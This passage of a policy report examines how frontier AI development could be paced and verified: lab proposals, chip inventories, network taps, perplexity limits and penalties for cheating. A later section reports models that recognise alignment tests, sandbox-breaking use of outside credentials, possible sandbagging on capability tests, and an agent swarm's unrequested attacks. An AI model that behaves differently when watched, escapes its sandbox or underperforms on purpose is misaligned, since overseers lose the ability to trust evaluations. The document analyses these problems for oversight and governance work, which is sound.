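A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." More than 1,200 people signed it within a day, and 1,324 had signed by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

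The signers asked only that the US government support international work on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask any company to slow down now, and they named no speed, trigger or deadline. Dean Ball, a signer who once advised the Trump White House on AI, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). So we can infer little from a signature about whether the signer would support MIRI's draft treaty, which would stop progress altogether.

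The signers spoke for themselves, not their companies. But Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. He said he had also discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

### From a request to a plan

In September, Amodei dropped the "if necessary" and said that companies must slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents worked together fanatically on attacks nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

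Amodei also said that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He now thinks that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, because current models show many of the failures that researchers need to understand. This answers a common objection to slowing down, but the value of a slowdown would depend on how companies used it, since a company that spent the time preparing a bigger training run would gain nothing in safety.

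His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. First, each company would admit the embedded evaluators described earlier. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). He expected progress to stay rapid but said it "should be slower than it otherwise could be," because safety cases and monitoring take time and money. He also said competitive pressure on America should not justify recklessness.

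Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, agreed with them that development needs to slow down. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. He launched xAI a few months later, and it later carried out the largest training run yet known. His agreement is welcome, but given his record, it isn't much evidence of what his company will do.

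The document that these companies signed at the White House later in September covered monitoring and audits but not the pace of development. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Four days later, Anthropic offered to collaborate but disputed OpenAI's suggested way of measuring ability.

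### Four things states could agree on

Amodei's third step leaves open what governments would actually agree to. He distinguishes four levels, which Huamani and Chan set out from the easiest to the hardest:

1. **A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses.** States would promise not to use AI to make biological weapons, for example, or to let their companies' customers do so.
2. **Shared testing.** The United States and its adversaries would test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
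3. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** States would cap how fast AI systems may develop better versions of themselves.
4. **Full pacing, or even a pause.** Participating governments would agree to substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

Most countries have already accepted the core of the first level by joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons however they are made. The ban on one narrow military use in Bessent's account of Shenzhen would also belong at this level. At the second level, the United States and China both test models at home, but they have no shared standard and no arrangement for accepting each other's results. They have agreed on nothing at the third or fourth level.

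Starting with the first two levels, which are easier to agree on, would mostly address misuse, but both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down concern AI that acts or improves without enough human control. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's own intrusions happened too early for a release test to stop them. Easy agreements could still build habits and contacts that make harder ones possible. But if Amodei is right that the danger could become severe within a year, governments don't have time to complete the first two levels before starting the third.

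Amodei argues that the third level is more achievable than it looks. He says that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, just as Cold War limits on missiles left each side with enough to deter the other. This argument fits the United States better than China. Suppose an American company is six months ahead and both countries halve their speed. The Chinese company would then need a year to reach its rival's current level, so the limit would preserve the American lead. China might still accept, because without a limit the leader's AI could accelerate its own development and leave everyone else much further behind. But Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for something in return, such as access to chips.

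### The case against

President Trump is the most important opponent of an agreed slowdown. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), and his administration wants to keep regulation light so that the United States stays ahead of China. His objection has some force even for people who take the dangers seriously, because a slowdown that China evaded would leave the United States with less influence over a technology that was still dangerous. Favaro and Clark similarly warn that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up.

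The money at stake adds to the pressure. Axios estimated in July that about 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to the AI boom, and a credible promise of slower progress could cost investors a lot of money.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says that companies worried about their speed can slow down without new rules. No law makes them race, and OpenAI paused its own training after the break-in. Favaro and Clark concede that a single company could pause immediately, but say this would mostly change who is in front. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of much safety work, but probably not of a joint speed limit.

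Others doubt that the promises are workable or independent enough. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in the current world. She suggested holding companies more responsible for the risks they create, or limiting their data centers' electricity and water use, which a government could do alone. Elham Tabassi of Brookings said outside auditing would remain under the companies' control until they made their commitments firm and public.

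Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to who would set the rules. Under Amodei's second step, he wrote, a few powerful labs in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology may advance. He does not think rules for such an important technology can come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver." Cohere competes with those labs, but a limit on the fastest developers would constrain Cohere last, so self-interest does not fully explain his objection. Amodei's November outline for legislation partly addresses the objection by giving a government agency the power to block models. That agency would still be American, and Cohere's customers and the Canadian government would have no vote in its decisions.

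## How could compliance be checked?

A national regulator checking a company would have much more access than a rival government checking the same company. The regulator can demand documents, enter the building and protect an employee who reports a violation. A rival government has none of these powers, so it depends on what the company's own government agrees to show it and what it can detect from outside. It also has to allow for the possibility that the company's government is helping to hide something.

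Compliance with a license is therefore easier to check than compliance with an international agreement, but a regulator still has to know what to ask for, and much of the information it receives comes from the developer. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that American, European and Chinese rules all require developers to report on their own systems, and warns that these reports do not replace outside checks.

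According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that the computing a developer declares matches its description and follows the rules, and that the developer has declared all of its computing. The paper describes six layers of verification that could do both: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

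Having several layers helps because a cheater has to get past all of them. If each of the six had only a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and they worked independently, together they would catch it 98 percent of the time. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a state that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

Researchers from China and the West have also begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they consider complementary. They also examine how to turn a broad aim into a claim specific enough to check. For example, an inspector could not check "We will develop AI safely", but could look for evidence that confirms or refutes "these chips did no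 training in March". Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding ones both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

### Counting chips and visiting data centers

The simplest method is an inventory of AI chips that records who owns them and where they are. It shows how much computing each party could do, but not what each party uses the chips for. New chips are fairly easy to count because they come from few factories.

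Existing chips are harder to count. Of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the large data centers that Epoch AI has identified from public sources hold only 15 percent of the chips.

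Inspectors can verify the location of declared chips by visiting the sites, counting the chips, installing cameras, and returning to check that none have been removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, says that countries could start such inspections immediately if they allowed each other in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as ready to use, but it takes a lot of labor and leaves gaps between visits. The same paper cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample chips, and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's creators say this level is not yet feasible.

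Inspectors could also be given wider access than counting requires. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work alongside staff at laboratories and data centers, search digital records and ask people about their projects. That would make it very hard to conduct a large unapproved training run at an inspected site. But this access would also show a rival's inspectors much commercially and militarily valuable work, and governments might refuse for that reason alone.

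Export controls offer a chance to practice verification. The United States already wants to know whether chips sold abroad stay with the approved buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests remote video inspections, walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera, and independent audits of whether exporters checked their customers. It rates both video methods as relatively established. Testing these methods on chip exports would be useful in itself and could help prepare for a wider agreement, although a buyer under export controls has much less power to resist checks than China would have under a treaty.

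### Searching from outside

Satellites can be used to look for data centers without anyone's permission. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which a program that looked for data centers in images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all of the smaller ones. There were only four of those, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better than this program did.

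Electricity records can narrow the search, because data centers use a lot of power day and night, while offices and shops use much less after closing. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate one by one. At a hundredth of that size, there are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000, and they are hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary business customers. The records belong to utilities in the country under suspicion, so outsiders need that country's cooperation to get them.

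All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state would probably have great difficulty concealing a site with 100,000 chips, but that nobody can completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers. A chip that stays under monitoring cannot end up in a hidden data center. This approach does little about chips that disappeared before monitoring began, so an agreement's first inventory would matter more than any later one.

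### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector cannot tell from a chip count whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Three kinds of device could help.

**Network taps.** Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A tap on the cables could record this traffic and let inspectors compare it with what the developer declared. Engineers could add taps to existing data centers, but the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips. Both sides would also have to trust the tap, and neither China nor the United States would accept a sealed box made by the other on its network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to solve this problem, though it is still a schematic design. The device would supply raw evidence of the network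 traffic, which someone would then have to interpret.

A cruder option than monitoring the network is to restrict it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to the outside. An existing model can still answer questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth. Training across many groups becomes impractical, because they would have to exchange very large model updates. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code, and the hardware would need only minor changes.

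**Power meters and other sensors** show how hard the chips are working, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably distinguish training from other work by power use alone if the operator was trying to disguise it. Meters are more useful for checking whether a developer's records account for all the electricity its chips used. If the records explain only half of it, inspectors know that something is missing.

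**Features inside the chip.** Some AI chips already have features that stop them from starting with unapproved software, or that protect data even from the data center's owner. Similar features could log the chip's work. Baker and colleagues say these features could give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but have unsolved technical problems and severe security risks, including suppliers that one side does not trust. Owners might also have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

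A server in a known place could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the server. This is much less intrusive than an inspection, but it works only if nobody can copy the secret key the chip uses to identify itself.

### Repeating some of the work

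Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the computations a developer has declared and check whether the results match. Suppose a developer divides a month's work into 100 segments and falsely describes five of them. An inspector who reruns 20 segments at random has a 68 percent chance of including at least one of the five. If the same cheating and inspection happened again the next month, the chance over both months would rise to 90 percent.

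The two sides would struggle to agree on where to run the check, because the developer will not send its code and model to a rival's computers, and the rival will not believe a result from the developer's own. They would need a small data center that both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order." Inspectors would also need to know how much variation to expect from an honest developer, since the same computation can give slightly different results when repeated. Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust. Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct without revealing the data. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues for records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Support from a Chinese scholar is encouraging because many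 proposals for verification come from American and British institutions.

Inspectors subtract the computation they have verified from the data center's total and check whether the remainder would be enough for a violation. For example, a data center with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, does about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of them, about 5 × 10²³ remain, which is half of MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The unexplained computation would reach that limit in about two months, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 16 years.

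### What people know

People who work on AI may be the best source of information about compliance available today. A large training run needs many engineers, and any of them could report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to implement. They are less sure how effective the programs would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

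A whistleblower in a domestic case can ask the government for protection, but one who reports the government's own cheating on an international agreement may be charged with treason. An agreement could let employees speak to foreign inspectors in private or offer them asylum, but few Chinese or American engineers with security clearances are likely to accept. A cheating state can also rehearse its staff for interviews, though inconsistent answers might still reveal something. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a possible aid but point out that governments could easily abuse it.

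Intelligence agencies would monitor compliance whether or not an agreement provided for it. They can intercept communications, recruit sources and break into networks without the other side's consent, and they have done this to monitor arms control agreements. But their findings are hard to use in public, because a government that accuses another of secret AI training may have to choose between revealing its source and asking everyone to take its word.

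### How near is any of this?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart were less optimistic about the technology. They found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed would need years of research, but that giving inspectors more access can often make up for immature technology. For example, a country that lets inspectors examine its chips in person does not need sensors that are impossible to hack.

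Serious work on verification has barely begun. In August 2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* described two pilots. Amodo, a hardware company, was building a system that uses network taps and repeated computations on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes what it finds, including failures. The second pilot is especially useful because a device should not be trusted if only its maker has tried to defeat it. But an agreement would have to cover millions of chips, far more than the single rack in Amodo's pilot.

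For the next year or two, verification would consist mainly of inventories, inspections, satellites and informants. Governments could make other methods available sooner by funding more pilot projects. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes build this capacity together. The work would be useful even without a treaty, because a national regulator could use most of the same tools.

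### What size of site can hide a violation?

How hard an agreement is to verify depends heavily on the limit it sets. Assume again that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40 percent of an H100's peak. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 100,000 chips about 29 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

MIRI's draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 chips undeclared. With 16 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about five years. MIRI's limits imply two years, but that figure assumes a faster, less precise number format. The table shows the group sizes in between.

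| Chips | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Prospects of finding the site from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 7 hours | Good, and hiding it is difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10 months | 3 days | Good, unless the owner hides it well |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | 29 days | Poor |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 79 years | 10 months | Very poor |
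| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 500 years | 5 years | Practically none |

To exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheater needs either many years or a site that satellites can probably find. A site with 1,000 chips can exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month and looks like any other building. A million or so chips may be unaccounted for, and one percent of them could exceed that lower limit in three days. MIRI's halt would therefore depend almost entirely on tracking chips and on people reporting violations, while satellites could be a real help in enforcing a looser limit.

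A cheater could also split a training run among several small sites connected over the internet. This is slower and less efficient, but the methods are improving, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centers.

Better algorithms make compliance harder to check in every row of the table. If the same result takes a third as much compute each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, then three years from now 16 chips could do in about 67 days what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first as thresholds fall. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones become more expensive, but there is no particular size at which they stop working.

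### Compute used after training

These calculations count only training. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume that abilities come from larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies have since turned to other methods, including letting a model "reason" at length before it answers. This reasoning uses computing power during inference, the running of a finished model, which no training limit counts.

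Proving that no training took place does not show that AI development stopped. A company could obey a strict limit on training and spend the month running an existing model on its 100,000 chips, which would still do 10²⁶ operations. The model might be answering customers, or it might be writing data to train a successor or designing better algorithms. These uses look the same from outside the building.

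*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having automated programs read all model inputs and outputs and flag forbidden research. It also suggests reviewing code and training data automatically so that inspectors need not see them. These checks would probably catch careless violations. But monitoring inputs and outputs amounts to searching the messages of everyone who uses AI, and a doctor or lawyer would reasonably object even if no human read them.

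*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a less invasive first step, in which companies would regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and independent auditors would check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs these audited reports, including plans that never mention computing power. For example, a company that promises to wait 60 days before using a new model internally could break the promise on chips that nobody is monitoring. He wants to slow research as well as training runs, because otherwise unused improvements would pile up and cause a sudden jump when training resumed.

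His case for seeing all the chips is convincing, but the categories would be hard to police. An engineer who uses AI to fix a bug in a training program is doing AI research, and a customer at another company who asks the same model for the same help may be too. An auditor could probably detect a company shifting half its computing from customers to research, but a shift of 3 percent would be much harder to notice.

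Some researchers would ban all training, so that inspectors only had to confirm that monitored chips were running permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in this approach, which could support a worldwide pause on training. Checking that training stays within a limit is technically harder but would let some of it continue. Lui warns against relying entirely on the easier method. Governments that could verify only a complete stop would have no way to agree on milder limits, even though they are more likely to accept them.

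### What should a limit measure?

A limit could be based on computing power, a model's test performance, or how well the model predicts text. Each is easier to check at a different time.

Computing power is still the only measure a regulator can know before training starts, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of test results grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it examined as over the two years before. The speedup came at about the time companies began to rely on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A threshold written for pretraining would not have detected it.

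Tested capability is closer to what people worry about. If they fear that a model could break into a power company's network, testers can build a similar network and see whether the model can break into it. But this test can be run only after the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the science of evaluations was still in its early stages, so many important properties might be impossible to verify even if inspectors solved every problem of security and secrecy.

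The third yardstick, perplexity, would be used for the limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on this measure. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower number is better. The model gives a probability to each word fragment that might come next, and a perplexity of 2 means that it is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

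Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, a small drop for the progress from the first ChatGPT to a model that does original mathematics. Under Pachocki's plan, each laboratory would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could monitor its models' behavior well enough to meet a stated milestone.

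Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a researcher at the testing organization METR who considers it much better than compute alone for this reason. Researchers can forecast a model's loss before training ends, so a company could stop training before its model reached the limit.

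Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but raised several objections. The most important is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. A limit on loss would therefore not distinguish OpenAI's GPT-4o from its reasoning model o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but on the capability index Kaplan used, o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o scores 127.

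A limit on improving pretraining could also increase the danger, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, and the model can learn to get them in ways nobody intended, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face break-in.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress by studying open-weight reasoning models, whose perplexity anyone can measure. He found that models with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52 percent of the speed of the best open models (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the rate of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies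 would shift money and people to work the cap didn't restrict. Halving the rate would still be a big achievement if an agreement aimed to slow progress, but not if it aimed to stop it.

Another problem is that each company measures its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic calculate loss on different sets of their own private code, so their numbers are not comparable. If a gap of 0.23 separates GPT-3.5 from a model that solves open problems, even a small difference between two test sets could hide a year of progress. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. One remedy would be for an outside body to test every company's models on its own secret collection of text. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays mentions outside checks, but Kaplan's reply does, including evaluators embedded in the laboratories.

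No single measure seems sufficient. A sensible rule could use compute to decide who must report, then use loss and test results to decide what happens next. A company that kept its compute and loss low but whose models did unexpectedly well in tests would warrant an inspection. This works only if the tests accurately measure what models can do.

### Models that recognize tests

Testers usually check whether a model will misbehave by observing it in an invented situation where it could. This works only if the model behaves as it would in a real situation. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

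Anthropic tested its own models by giving them chances to use passwords or files from outside the closed environment they were working in. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). However, the new model's output also included suspicions of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Some of the improvement may be genuine and some may appear only when the model detects signs of a test, and nobody can yet say how much of each.

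Even a well-behaved model could detect that a scenario looks artificial, so recognizing a test does not prove that a model behaves differently because of it. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic or study records of how people actually use the model. But testers who check only whether the model's output mentions a possible test will miss cases where the model detects one without mentioning it.

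A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of ability less than tests of behavior. A model that breaks into a test network can break into networks, whether or not it recognized the test. If it fails, it may lack the skill, the tester may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back. Tests of ability can therefore provide strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but only weak evidence that it is safe.

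For a license, it therefore matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. One alarming test could be enough if the government has to show that a model is dangerous, as under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. But if the developer has to show that its model is safe, the safety case should need other support as well as a long list of passed tests, such as limits on what the model can reach, monitoring that works even if the model tries to evade it, and a period of restricted use in which any problems could emerge.

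An agreement between states has two further problems. China might show American testers a different model from the one it uses, so testers would need proof that the two are identical. Secure areas inside existing chips can provide some proof, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could withstand a determined state. A government could also train its model to recognize foreign tests so that it passes them. Dong would like safety assessments to rest on tests that third parties can repeat. Repeatable tests make results harder to invent, but the more often testers repeat a test, the more likely it is that the next model has been trained on it. The two countries would need a supply of new tests that both had approved and neither had shown to its developers.

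## What happens when someone breaks the rules?

Detection deters violations only if violators lose something as a result. Much of the work on verification does not cover these consequences. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, acknowledge that they do not specify what should follow detection or what would make the response a deterrent.

Suppose that cheating is worth 10 to a company or a government if nobody notices, and costs it 30 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, the cheater can expect to gain

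10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* = 10 − 40*p*

This falls below zero once *p* exceeds 25 percent. More generally, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection exceeds the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. Inspectors who miss most violations can still deter them, as long as the penalty is large and the cheater expects it to be imposed. But a sensible cheater will use whichever method inspectors cover worst. Baker and colleagues estimate that a verification system is only about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, so the chance of detection there has to exceed 25 percent.

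### Can a fine deter a company?

The table compares the penalties in the laws and bills described earlier with the revenue of a hypothetical developer that brings in $10 billion a quarter, or about $110 million a day.

| Penalty | What it would cost this developer |
|---|---|
| California's maximum of $1 million per violation | 13 minutes of revenue |
| New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation | 39 minutes of revenue |
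| FRONTIER Act, up to $1 million per violation per day | Just under 1 percent of revenue while one violation lasts |
| FRONTIER Act, up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | 9 percent of revenue while the defiance lasts |
| EU AI Act, up to 3 percent of annual revenue | $1.2 billion, or 11 days of revenue |
| Suspension of its main product | Most of its revenue while the suspension lasts |

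Now suppose that skipping a safety test lets the developer launch a month early and earn an extra $1 billion, which it keeps even if a regulator finds out later. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. Even the EU's maximum fine is too low, and California's would be negligible by comparison.

A fixed fine alone can't deter a company of this size, but it could easily destroy a small one. At $1 million a day, Larkspur, the hypothetical start-up, would owe its entire three-year revenue of $30 million within a month. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying fines to revenue or by making the company hand over whatever it earned from the violation.

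Suspension is a much stronger threat because it takes away what the company cheated to get. A court can do the same by ordering the company to stop (an injunction), though usually more slowly. But suspension also hurts customers. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, a regulator will hesitate to suspend it, and the developer knows this. The US government did force a popular Anthropic product offline in June 2026, so the threat is credible, but that product had been on sale for only a short time.

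A regulator could instead leave the existing model in service and forbid the developer to train or release the next one. Customers could keep using the current model, but the developer would fall behind its competitors. This seems the best penalty for a serious violation by a large company, and under a licensing regime the regulator could impose it just by refusing the next license.

The threat of losing access to a market deters a company only as much as that market is worth to it. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe might leave if complying with European rules cost more than that revenue.

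Prison differs from other penalties because a company cannot serve the sentence for its executives. But the FRONTIER Act reserves prison for willful defiance of an emergency order, and prosecutors would need to prove what a particular person knew. That may be difficult when dozens of people contribute to a decision.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would require every member country to punish forbidden AI research severely enough to deter it. A footnote suggests that countries might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The draft's commentary also suggests a role for rewards. In 1994, governments set up a center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, and a halt would also put many AI researchers out of work.

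### What can anyone do to a state?

The draft treaty has an unusually fast complaints procedure. A government accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser is still not satisfied, it could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council calling for the inspection. If the council finds a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

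The council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, which is a serious flaw because either the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it within 12 hours. The AI council has only two members, so it would need to let either one order an inspection of the other.

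If the accused state is a superpower, the others have four main options.

**Withholding benefits, especially chips,** could work well against a country that imports its chips, but would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of them. US export controls already deny China the best chips, so an agreement would first have to give China something worth losing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal in the first place. If the threat succeeds, the United States will presumably have to lift it, but could renew it if China cheated.

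Iran and North Korea have endured economic sanctions for years. Sanctions on the United States or China would also badly damage the economies of the countries imposing them, which makes the threat less credible.

If China caught the United States running a forbidden project, it could withdraw from the agreement and restart its own. The threat is credible because China wouldn't need anyone's vote and would probably want to restart anyway. But withdrawing would end the agreement, so it is a poor response to a small or doubtful violation.

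Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a project to build superintelligence in any country, whether or not that country had signed. These actions include hacking to sabotage the project, seizing chips and military strikes. The attacker could use them only as a last resort, except in an emergency. It would also have to publish its reasons, avoid seizing territory, and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack but would not have to approve it beforehand.

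The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly American and Israeli, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. It also cites the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but China does, and an American strike on a Chinese data center could start a nuclear war. Even if a country had promised not to retaliate, it seems unlikely to keep that promise once attacked. Force can also make verification harder, as when Iran suspended cooperation with IAEA inspectors after the 2025 strikes.

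States might attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centers and power supplies, to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first. It also reviews reasons to doubt this forecast. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models a single round of US-China competition and finds that both sides sabotage each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. If the race leads to such attacks anyway, written limits on force are better than none. They would be most useful for sabotage, which a government can do quietly and its rival can choose to overlook.

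### When the gain is a lasting lead

The 25 percent result depends on the prize for cheating being small. If the penalty stays at 30 but successful cheating brings a lasting strategic lead worth 1,000, the chance of detection has to exceed 1,000 ÷ 1,030, or about 97 percent, to deter it.

Even that is too optimistic, because the formula holds only if getting caught cancels the gain. If inspectors discover the project only after it has succeeded, the cheater keeps its 1,000 and loses 30 to the penalty. It still gains 970, so it would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. Raising the penalty may not help, since a country with a decisive lead might be able to ignore sanctions.

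When a violator stands to gain the most, detection has to come early enough to stop the project. Scher and Thiergart say that verification and enforcement should make a violation several orders of magnitude harder. One of their examples is making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, which gives the other side time to respond.

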